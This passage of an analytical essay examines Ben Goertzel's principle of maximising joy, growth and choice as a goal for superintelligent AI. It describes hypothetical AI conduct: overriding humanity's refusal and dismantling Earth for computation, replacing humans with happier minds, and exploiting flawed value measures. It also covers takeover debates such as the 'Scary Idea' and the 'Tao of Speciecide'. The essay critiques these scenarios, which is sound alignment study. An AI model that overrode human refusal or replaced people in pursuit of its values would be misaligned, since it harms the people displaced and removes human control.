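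| Future | Joy | Growth | Choice | Equal weights | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 9 | 9 | 1 | 6.33 | **7.4** | 3.4 |
| Shared world | 6 | 6 | 8 | **6.67** | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| Private simulations | 5 | 1 | 10 | 5.33 | 4.4 | **7.9** |

Different weights can lead to different futures, and Goertzel's principle permits all of them. If joy and growth have equal weight, the AI replaces humanity when the weight on choice is below 0.3 and moves everyone into simulations when it is above 0.6. Weighting all three values equally gives choice one third, which is just enough in this example for humanity to survive.

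The scores are as uncertain as the weights. Private simulations get 1 for growth on the assumption that their inhabitants produce nothing new. But some inhabitants might build very complex worlds, which would contain patterns even if nobody else saw them. If that raised the growth score to 8, private simulations would average 7.67 and rank first with equal weights. An unclear definition of growth can therefore change the outcome even when everyone agrees on the weights.

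Another problem with the ten-point scale is that growth may have no upper limit, since new minds could go on making patterns for as long as they had matter and energy. Suppose they would make a hundred times as much pattern as the shared world, so that replacement scores 600 for growth instead of 9. Replacement then wins under all three sets of weights, including the one that gives choice 0.7. If the AI can measure growth in ever larger numbers but choice only on a short scale, growth will eventually outweigh choice whatever fixed weight choice is given.

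Programmers could instead multiply the scores, which would give replacement 9 × 9 × 1 = 81, the shared world 6 × 6 × 8 = 288 and private simulations 5 × 1 × 10 = 50. The shared world also scores highest under the other two sets of weights if the programmers use the weights as exponents. Multiplication favors balanced futures because one very low score pulls down the whole result. It might suit Goertzel's intentions better than the weighted average he proposed, though a large enough gain in growth would still outweigh a low score elsewhere. But choosing to multiply is also a moral decision, because it makes a world without growth nearly worthless, and people content in their simulations would have good reason to object.

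Goertzel accepted in A Cosmist Manifesto that there is "no perfect, one-size-fits-all solution" when joy and growth conflict, or when one being's joy conflicts with another's. He advised people to "obsolete the dilemma", meaning to change the technology or the point of view until the conflict goes away. For example, if people could grow meat without animals, they would not have to choose between eating meat and sparing cows. An AI might likewise find a fourth future that scores 9 for everything, which would win under every set of weights in the table. This is sensible advice, and a superintelligence would be better at following it than people are. But it helps least when two parties want the same limited matter and energy, and the choice of weights matters most in those cases.

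The principle does rule out some futures, however the three values are weighted. A lifeless universe scores zero on all three, and a dictatorship whose subjects are miserable, idle and obedient scores lower on each than the shared world does. An AI can use the values to avoid futures like these, but they offer much less guidance when each possible future is better in some respect.

### What a short list leaves out

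A value missing from the list has no weight. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are numerous and cannot be reduced to one or two simple aims, and that leaving out even one could ruin the future. The danger is that a powerful optimizer may sacrifice anything it has no instructions about to get more of what it was told to pursue. Suppose a client asks a builder for the largest and warmest house possible at a given price, and the builder follows these instructions exactly. Even if the builder has nothing against windows, the house will have none, because they cost money and let out heat.

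One of Yudkowsky's examples was boredom. An AI with every human value except the dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. Goertzel's list avoids this problem because it includes growth, which rules out such repetition.

A harder case for the three values comes from *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, in which Yudkowsky recalls meeting the futurist Greg Stock, who predicted that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible but said he would never take them. Stock replied that they would be far more fun than doing the work, and each man's attitude surprised the other.

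Suppose an AI makes all the discoveries and the scientists take the pills. Joy increases because the pills give more of it than real discovery does, and growth increases because the AI is a better scientist. If the scientists chose the pills, the AI also respected their choice. But the scientists lose the achievement of finding things out for themselves. Goertzel's list does not include this kind of achievement, nor honesty, fairness or love for a particular person.

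Goertzel has a good answer, which is that valuing choice can make up for everything the list omits. The AI doesn't need a complete list of human values if people are there to act on their own values. Yudkowsky, who cares about real discovery, can refuse the pill, and an AI that values choice has a reason to let him. Someone who cares about fairness can choose to live in a fair society.

But this works only as long as somebody holds those values. An AI might design new minds with no interest in finding things out for themselves or in being fair to one another. They would never choose to do either, so both values would disappear without the AI overruling anyone's choice. The AI would have no reason to give these minds such interests unless doing so increased joy or growth. Choice therefore protects the unlisted values of people alive when the AI takes over, except where joy and growth outweigh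 it, but does little to pass those values on.

Philip Sutton objected that Goertzel's proposal left out the preservation of what already exists. Muehlhauser and Helm make a general argument about machines that maximize pleasure, minimize suffering, satisfy desires or obey rules. Their reasoning extends to Goertzel's principle because it too is a short statement of what to maximize.

Muehlhauser and Helm begin with moral philosophy, where critics have found a disturbing consequence of each theory. If pleasure is all that matters, people ought to plug themselves into a machine that stimulates it. If promises are binding, a man who has promised to meet a friend for lunch may have to drive past the victim of a car crash. A machine that wanted only to minimize human suffering could painlessly kill everyone. They conclude that philosophers probably have not yet found a theory that people would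 want a machine to enforce throughout the universe. They admit that they cannot show this for every theory, and invite readers to test others in the same way. Testing Voluntary Joyous Growth this way produces results like the wallpaper planet and the tiny puzzle-solvers.

Their second line of evidence comes from brain science. Human choices result from several systems, including one that repeats whatever worked before and another that plans toward goals. How much people value something also shifts with their attention and with whether they feel they own it. This is good evidence that human values are complicated and that nobody can identify them by introspection alone.

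It is weaker evidence that a good future has to contain all the complications. Muehlhauser and Helm themselves suggest that people's values might become simpler after careful reflection. They ask whether a person who could choose his own preferences would still demand regular doses of ice cream. Goertzel could reply that joy, growth and choice are what would remain once people had discarded the accidents of evolution and culture. That may be true, but testing this prediction would require a detailed study of human values, which the short list was supposed to make unnecessary.

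Goertzel rejected the idea that human values are delicate. In a 2010 blog post, which the economist Robin Hanson quoted in *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, he wrote that human value had evolved, already took many forms, and seemed "fairly robust". He also called the rival goal of friendliness to humans "rather nebulous", much as he had questioned whether humaneness was well defined.

The variety of human cultures gives Goertzel some support. A medieval monk, a Mbuti hunter and a software engineer in California live by very different values, and each might still recognize something good in the others' lives. They all have human brains, though, with much the same capacity for affection, curiosity and grief. The variety shows that people can change their customs a great deal without losing what matters, but not what would happen if an AI kept only three human values.

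Hanson was also skeptical of Friendly AI, for a different reason. He expected competition to produce creatures with different values from people today, and thought this was acceptable, if not ideal, since people's values already differ from their ancestors'. Someone who agrees with him will worry less about an incomplete list of values. Yudkowsky's argument is persuasive to people who would think it bad to lose friendship or fairness even if no future mind missed them.

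### A standard for judging ethical systems

Goertzel meant his principle for judging ethical systems, not as an AI's only instructions. Teachers would also instruct the AI in at least one of those systems. Much of the objection that the three values are too vague therefore doesn't apply to his proposal. For example, an AI that has learned not to drug people doesn't need to work out whether to do so from the definition of joy.

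People often use vague standards in this way. A family court applying "the best interests of the child" can draw on earlier cases, expert witnesses and a long tradition. Scientists manage with Karl Popper's equally general aim, though Goertzel noted that they have often misjudged how much empirical content a theory had. He suggested adding to Popper's rule that the judges should be a community of minds with increasing intelligence and self-awareness. His ethical principle could be understood in the same way, with people and AIs working out together what counts as joy or growth.

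This makes a vague principle workable but gives most of the power to the judges. Suppose a town wants to keep its valley as it is, and an AI wants to build a laboratory there. One ethical system allows this if the benefits are large enough, and another requires the town's consent. The first system probably produces more growth and the second more choice. To decide which serves the principle better, the judges have to weigh growth against choice, so they face the problem in the table again when choosing between systems. This may be somewhat easier than deciding individual cases, since they can compare how the two systems work out over many cases and need not get every one right. But they also have to predict each system's effects for centuries, which is harder than judging one laboratory.

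An AI being taught might also learn the wrong lesson, a risk Yudkowsky saw in training a machine on smiles. Muehlhauser and Helm repeat a story, possibly a legend, about an army that trained a neural network to detect tanks hidden in a forest. The network did well until researchers tested it on new photographs. In the original set, all the pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognize shadows. An AI might similarly learn to respect the choices people announce and ignore the wishes of anyone who keeps quiet. A superintelligence would also create situations that none of its lessons covered, where it would have to fall back on the principle.

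Muehlhauser and Helm assume that the machine takes its instructions literally, like the genie. Language models have weakened this assumption because they usually interpret an ordinary request much as a person would. Programmers no longer have to define happiness before a machine can use the word sensibly, which removes some of the vagueness. But people who understand "happiness" and "choice" well still disagree about whether to stop a friend from drinking too much, and learning both words from them would not teach an AI which side to take.

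Goertzel expected experiments to supply the missing precision. In his 2012 dialogue with Muehlhauser, he said that not everything needs to be precise, and that mathematicians state a definition and work out its consequences rather than look for the one right definition. Muehlhauser thought that imagining how to program an idea into an AI was a good way to force a more exact answer. The two were discussing how to reason about the world, but the same difference applies to values. Goertzel would start with rough definitions of joy, growth and choice and correct them as he saw what early AIs did with them.

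Experiments could help a great deal with this. If a simple AI in a simulated world began to cover everything with wallpaper, its programmers would know that their measure of growth was wrong. They could also run the same simulated society under several sets of weights and show people the results, from which people would learn more than from a list of numbers. Many faults would appear in such experiments, though some might not appear until an AI was powerful enough to exploit them.

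The experimenters would still need a way to recognize a fault. An AI that covers its world with wallpaper is succeeding by the measure it was given, and people would call the result a failure because they care about something the measure misses. Each time the experimenters corrected a definition or a weight, they would rely on their own larger and less orderly set of values. Goertzel doubted that humaneness could survive in a self-modifying AI, but making his three values precise would require something very like it.

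## What would happen to human beings

In his February 2004 essay, Goertzel called Joyous Growth without choice, a version of his own principle, "definitively un-Friendly" because humans are far from maximally happy and are "basically begging to be transcended". He thought a universe run on joy and growth alone would probably not preserve the human race. He also mentioned a separate objection to Friendly AI, that it may be unwise to devote matter and energy to humans when some other form of existence could use them.

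Adding choice to the AI's values was meant to improve people's prospects, but Goertzel did not promise that it would save them. He doubted that anyone could guarantee people the option of living on Earth as they do now. He held that a Transcension makes all earlier expectations obsolete, which would include any promise made to humans.

An AI might endanger people by losing its values or misunderstanding them. But it could endanger them even if it kept all three values and understood them perfectly.

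### A superintelligence that wants the Earth

Suppose a superintelligence that follows Voluntary Joyous Growth wants to take the Earth apart and build computers from it to run new minds, happier and more inventive than people. It offers to copy every human into digital form first, as the AI in Broderick's novel does. The humans refuse, because they want to keep their bodies and their planet.

The superintelligence could gain a great deal by using all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which is about 170,000 trillion watts. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If the AI's minds needed as much power as brains do, that sunlight could run more than eight quadrillion of them, or about a million new minds for every person alive.

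If the superintelligence counts as a being with a will, Goertzel's rule for conflicting choices strongly favors its choice over the humans', because its plan would create far more happiness and growth. The humans' refusal matters only because overriding it would make them unhappy, and the AI could keep that unhappiness small by acting quickly and painlessly.

If the AI is only a referee, with no will of its own to conflict with anyone's, as a defender of the principle might argue, then the conflict rule does not apply at first. But the AI would still have to weigh the refusal against the joy and growth it could create, and a large enough gain would outweigh it. The conflict rule would also apply once the AI had built new minds elsewhere, such as on the Moon, and they asked for the Earth.

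Goertzel wrote that even if superhuman AIs found that another use of humans' matter and energy would maximize joy and growth, people's choices would "still be respected and figured into the equation". Respecting a refusal means abiding by it, however much good overriding it would do. Figuring it into the equation is a weaker protection, because other benefits can outweigh it, just as a road planner may count a homeowner's objection as a drawback and still demolish the house. Goertzel's conflict rule gives humanity only this weaker protection, but people would be safe only if the AI treated their refusal as binding.

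### What would make a refusal final

The AI needs a rule about whose choice governs what. Giving choice more weight would not be enough, because unlimited growth would eventually outweigh it. Nor would giving it absolute priority, since the new minds on the Moon make choices too. The owner of a house decides what happens to it, even if a burglar would enjoy it more. An AI could give each person the same control over their own body and some share of the universe's matter and energy.

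The share could be tiny. Less than a billionth of the Sun's light reaches the Earth, so an AI could grant the right by leaving the planet alone and still have nearly all of that light. But an AI that only adds up joy, growth and choice would have no reason to grant it, because even the light that reaches the Earth could support quadrillions of minds.

Goertzel described a society with rules of this kind in *Will Decreasing Scarcity Allow us to Approach an Optimal (Meta-)Society?* (2010), which revisits a plan he wrote at 19. Society would consist of many small groups, each free to run its own plot of land as it liked. A central government would stop the groups from invading or robbing one another and from imprisoning their own members. Goertzel argued that this "meta-society" would be close to the best possible one if land and resources were plentiful. If people discovered a better social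 order, they could set it up on their own land. He expected space colonies and digital minds to make this abundance more realistic. People who wanted to stay human could presumably have their own territories.

Goertzel also recognized that the argument assumes either that everyone has roughly equal power or that any far more powerful agents have "the will to obey the central government". A superhuman AI would have to choose to respect the arrangement, though he thought a benevolent one might itself serve as the government.

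Human territories would therefore be only as safe as the AI's commitment to leaving them alone, and Voluntary Joyous Growth does not include that commitment. Programmers could add it, but they would then have to decide how much territory belongs to whom, and whether a growing human population could claim more later. Protecting these territories would also leave somewhat less growth in the universe. Goertzel might not always accept that, since he had said he would choose growth over preservation if the universe ever filled up.

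### The Tao of Speciecide

The conflict disappears if humans agree to die out. Friedrich Nietzsche complained that people die badly because they don't know when or how to die, and he thought a mature mind would choose its own time. Goertzel extended this idea to a whole species and called it the "Tao of Speciecide". Humanity would recognize that it should end, because it had "brilliantly and dangerously obsoleted itself", and would do so gracefully. He saw beauty in this, and also in Friendly AI's attempt to preserve humane values against the current of the universe, but he wasn't overwhelmingly attracted to either extreme.

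He wrote that he was being "intentionally outrageous" to counterbalance what he saw as too much emphasis on preserving humanity, and he did not offer the idea as a plan. He did not want the human race to destroy itself for the sake of beauty or to make room for more intelligent beings. He did not know whether its survival was best in some general sense, but he had a "very strong personal bias" in favor of it and said he would never act against his own species. He also required permission, since his principle does not favor extinguishing beings without it. But if a species wanted to end itself so that something better could use its matter and energy, he thought it would be compassionate to let it.

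The comparison with one person's death fails on the question of permission. A dying man can decide for himself, but a species has no will apart from the wills of its members, some of whom are children too young to agree to anything. If 99.9 percent of eight billion people agreed that humanity should end, eight million would still refuse. Goertzel's wording suggests that each being has to agree, in which case those eight million could go on living and having children. If a majority could decide for everyone, the rest would die because other people thought it was a good death.

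The human species could also end without anyone being killed. Over several centuries, people might become something other than human, or live long lives and have no children. Everyone alive would have consented, and the only humans who lost anything would be those never born. This gradual ending is the most defensible form of Goertzel's idea. Whether it would be a loss depends on whether the human race matters apart from the people who belong to it at any one time.

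Even then, the consent would have to be genuine, and a superhuman AI might be able to talk people into almost anything. Goertzel had faced a smaller version of this problem in his plan for city-states, some of which might brainwash their citizens. He found no solution, because "one person's education is another person's brainwashing".

Calling people "obsoleted" also assumes that they are tools for producing joy. A typewriter is obsolete because people who want to write now have better tools. But a woman who enjoys her garden and her friends is not a tool for producing joy, so a mind that produces more of it does not make her obsolete.

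### Winning people over

In practical politics, Goertzel was far more cautious. He preferred persuading people to deceiving them or acting against their will. To win their support, he was willing to compromise on a Transcension guided by Voluntary Joyous Growth, but in which "every possible effort" would be made to let all humans go on living on Earth as they do now.

Goertzel did not expect even this to be popular. The United States had outlawed hallucinogens and many kinds of stem cell research, and opponents of transhumanism had repeatedly sued Alcor, a company that preserves the dead at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them.

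If an AI's builders try to win support by promising to let people live as they are, that promise protects people only while their opposition can make a difference. Voters who can close a laboratory could not shut down a superintelligence, so people would then depend on what the AI valued. Letting them live as they are would therefore have to be one of the AI's own goals.

If 60 percent of people accept a risk of extinction, the other 40 percent have to run it too. Goertzel hoped that education would convince a majority that the rewards were worth the risks, and wrote that "democracy is satisfied" in that case. He was encouraged that people have eventually embraced nearly every new technology. But they usually did so after seeing it work, and they could stop using it if it disappointed them, whereas nobody can try out a Transcension beforehand.

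In the same essay, Goertzel thought it would be very hard to spread improvements to the human brain or genome because so many people oppose them. But he thought a small group could bring about a Transcension by building an AGI that changed the whole world, even if most people disliked the idea. His preference for persuasion would then protect the public only if that group shared it.

### The "Scary Idea"

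Other people thought Goertzel's own work might end the human race. Goertzel recalls in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025) that in 2000 Yudkowsky visited Webmind, Goertzel's AI company in New York, and tried to persuade the team to stop building AGI, or at least to think hard about safety. Yudkowsky was less worried then than he later became, because he believed he knew how to build a benevolent superintelligence himself.

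The dispute grew harsher in 2010, when Goertzel wrote a blog post about his OpenCog project. Readers influenced by the Singularity Institute replied that they hoped the project would fail. One wrote that anyone who went ahead without being completely sure of safety was "committing the Holocaust". The institute itself had helped to fund OpenCog in 2008, and Goertzel, who had held the title of director of research there, was still an adviser.

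He answered that October in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The Scary Idea, as he worded it, was that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design, or something close to one, is highly likely to bring about an involuntary end to the human race. He could not find a clear written argument for this, so he assembled one from four claims he had often heard:

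- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
- Human values are so complex and fragile that an AI with roughly human values could soon lose its respect for them.
- An AGI above a certain level of intelligence is fairly likely to improve itself very quickly, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
- Unless that process starts from a provably friendly design, it will probably produce an AI that does not respect people's right to exist.

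Goertzel found the first claim reasonably plausible and agreed much less with the others. He thought human values were robust. He considered a hard takeoff possible, but very unlikely before an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent person. He had no strong sense of how likely the fourth claim was. He doubted that anyone could prove a practical AGI safe, because the proof would rely on today's physics, which scientists may revise, and on an exact definition of safety, which nobody has.

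Goertzel was more afraid of "nasty humans" using early AGIs for destruction. He still wanted researchers to learn from experiments, starting with artificial toddlers and robot butlers. He also argued that people would die because of delay, since advanced AGI could cure diseases. When people accused him of planning a Holocaust, he replied that avoiding beneficial AGI because of speculative worries was "killing my grandma".

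Goertzel was right that the institute had not proved its case. Muehlhauser agreed in their 2012 dialogue that it had never published a clear, formal argument that satisfied him. But the lack of proof that AGI will kill everyone does not show that the danger is small, and Goertzel needed to know roughly how large it was to decide whether his grandmother's life justified the risk. About 60 million people die each year, or about 0.75% of those alive. Even if AGI would prevent all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would save more of the people now living than it would lose if the delay lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Goertzel had no estimate precise enough to tell whether it would.

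In the same post, he said he hoped to become "a transhuman superbeing" and wanted everyone else to have the chance, but did not want anyone forced to take it. He wanted "the good old fashioned human race" to continue if some people wished to stay as they were. This sounds more protective than the end of the 2004 essay, where he wrote that leaving the universe a legacy of voluntary joyous growth was "a lot more important" than whether humanity lasts for millions of years. The two statements are consistent, because he also asked in 2004 for the "freedom to be human" to survive, but he put different hopes first in each.

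### Goertzel's view since then

Goertzel (2015) continued the argument in *Superintelligence*, a long review of Bostrom's book about superintelligence. He summarized Bostrom as wanting heavy regulation of advanced AI, and perhaps only a small set of government-approved researchers working on it. He also discussed "open-ended intelligence", an idea from the researchers Weaver and Veitas that has since become central to his thinking. On this view, an intelligent system maintains itself as an individual and also grows into something new, rather than simply pursuing a fixed goal.

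Goertzel's doubts about proofs of safety grew. In 2010 he thought such proofs were probably impossible for any practical system, and in May 2024 he published a post titled "Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept". In an October 2025 essay, he replied to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He granted that nobody can be certain AGI won't lead to human extinction, but he thought it took a failure of imagination to conclude from this uncertainty that everybody would die.

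Goertzel has given different accounts of how a superintelligence would regard people. In *Never work with children or animals … or humans*, Chace reports a podcast conversation from about 2023 in which Goertzel said it would most likely be indifferent to them. He still described a generous future in which some people would stay broadly human but lose most of their pains, others would fuse with a "superhuman god-mind", and anyone could switch between the two at will.

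By 2026 he was more hopeful about the AI's attitude. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, an episode of a podcast about AI risk, Shapira asked him whether superintelligences would care about humans. Goertzel answered that "if we do it right", they would care by default about humans and other sentient beings. The two answers are consistent if the earlier one was about superintelligence in general and the later one about a carefully designed AI. Whether the AI cares matters a great deal to people, because an indifferent AI that had a use for the Earth would have no reason to leave it to them.

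Shapira raised a similar conflict, arguing that AIs are getting better at achieving goals but everyone lives on the same "game board", so one agent's success can mean another's failure. Goertzel called this "a very childish and irrelevant way to look at the universe". He thought a superintelligence would not care about accumulating resources, and that people who expect it to are projecting human motives onto it. He said he can outrun his five-year-old daughter and all her friends at tag, but that this hardly sums up what he has achieved in life. He also argued that minds can solve more hard problems by cooperating and sharing ideas than by competing.

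Goertzel is a safe playmate for his daughter because he loves her and needs nothing she has. In the conflict over the Earth, the superintelligence needs something people have in order to grow, and growth is one of the values Goertzel would give it. The benefits of cooperation might not protect people either, because they may be unable to help a superintelligence with hard problems. Goertzel recalled that he and Yudkowsky used to think of humans as roughly as intelligent as amoebas compared with a superintelligence.

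His better answer is to build an AI that cares about people from the start. He told Shapira that compassion and benefit to others should be among its top goals. In 2004 he had left compassion off his list because he thought the other values implied it. Including it could change the outcome for humans, because an AI that felt compassion for the people living on Earth would have a reason to spare them. The quadrillions of minds it might build there do not yet exist, so they do not need its compassion.

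Goertzel believes he has a reasonably rigorous mathematical argument that a well-designed AI that is already compassionate would probably stay so. He has also looked for an argument that a nasty AI would become compassionate, but has not found one that convinces him. Much therefore depends on who builds the first AGI. He thinks the most dangerous period will fall between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, when leaders such as Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin might use the machines against one another. Asked for the probability of doom, he jokingly answered "π percent" because he thinks nobody can calculate it.

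Goertzel expects human-level AGI in about 2029, an AI well above human level 6 to 12 months later, and one far above it within another year or two. That leaves little time for the program of public education he proposed in 2004. Yet when Shapira asked whether he would make every AI breakthrough arrive in half the time if he could, he said yes, because he thinks his group will reach AGI first anyway. Even if he is right, this would halve the time everyone else has to prepare, and if he is wrong, it would also bring about the outcome he fears sooner.

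### Should humans want successors?

Some AI researchers welcome the prospect of machines replacing humanity. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 interview that a succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable. His reasons were that no authority speaks for all of humanity, that researchers will work out how intelligence functions and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He suggested that people could see these beings as their offspring. This predicts who will hold power but leaves open what they may do to everyone else, because parents who expect their children to outlive them do not thereby agree to be driven from their homes.

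Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed merging with the machines instead. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes him as calling a merger "our best scenario" in 2016. He thought that otherwise people would enslave the AI or it would enslave them. The article takes this to mean that humanity would become the new superintelligent species. If so, merging is itself a kind of succession, although those who merge might experience it as survival. Goertzel wants merging to be optional. But if people who refused had no power to defend their share of the world, many might merge out of fear rather than by free choice.

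The case against preferring humans is that species membership seems to be the wrong kind of reason for preferring anyone. Philosophers such as Peter Singer have argued this about animals, and Goertzel said something similar about machines. He valued humanity greatly, but mainly for the joy, growth and freedom expressed in its mathematics, families and rock bands, rather than for its two legs and two cerebral hemispheres. If other minds could express joy, growth and freedom more fully, favoring humans simply for being human would be like favoring one's own nation.

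People who object to being replaced do not have to disagree with any of this. They can say that someone who already exists has a claim to go on living, even if a better successor could take their place. It would be wrong, for example, for a couple to send back their adopted child because the agency had found a more gifted one. The claim does not depend on species, so it would also protect a digital mind from being deleted to make room for a happier one. A person can believe that machines might matter as much as humans and still think it wrong to replace anybody.

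This argument protects individuals but not the human race, which could still die out once everyone now alive had died or changed into something else. To object to that, people need a reason to care about humanity itself. The British philosopher Bernard Williams offered one in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who conclude that the world would be better without humans, and he thought people could take humanity's side without first proving the aliens wrong. This loyalty is close to what Goertzel called his personal bias, but he left it out of his principle, so an AI that followed the principle would lack it unless its builders added it.
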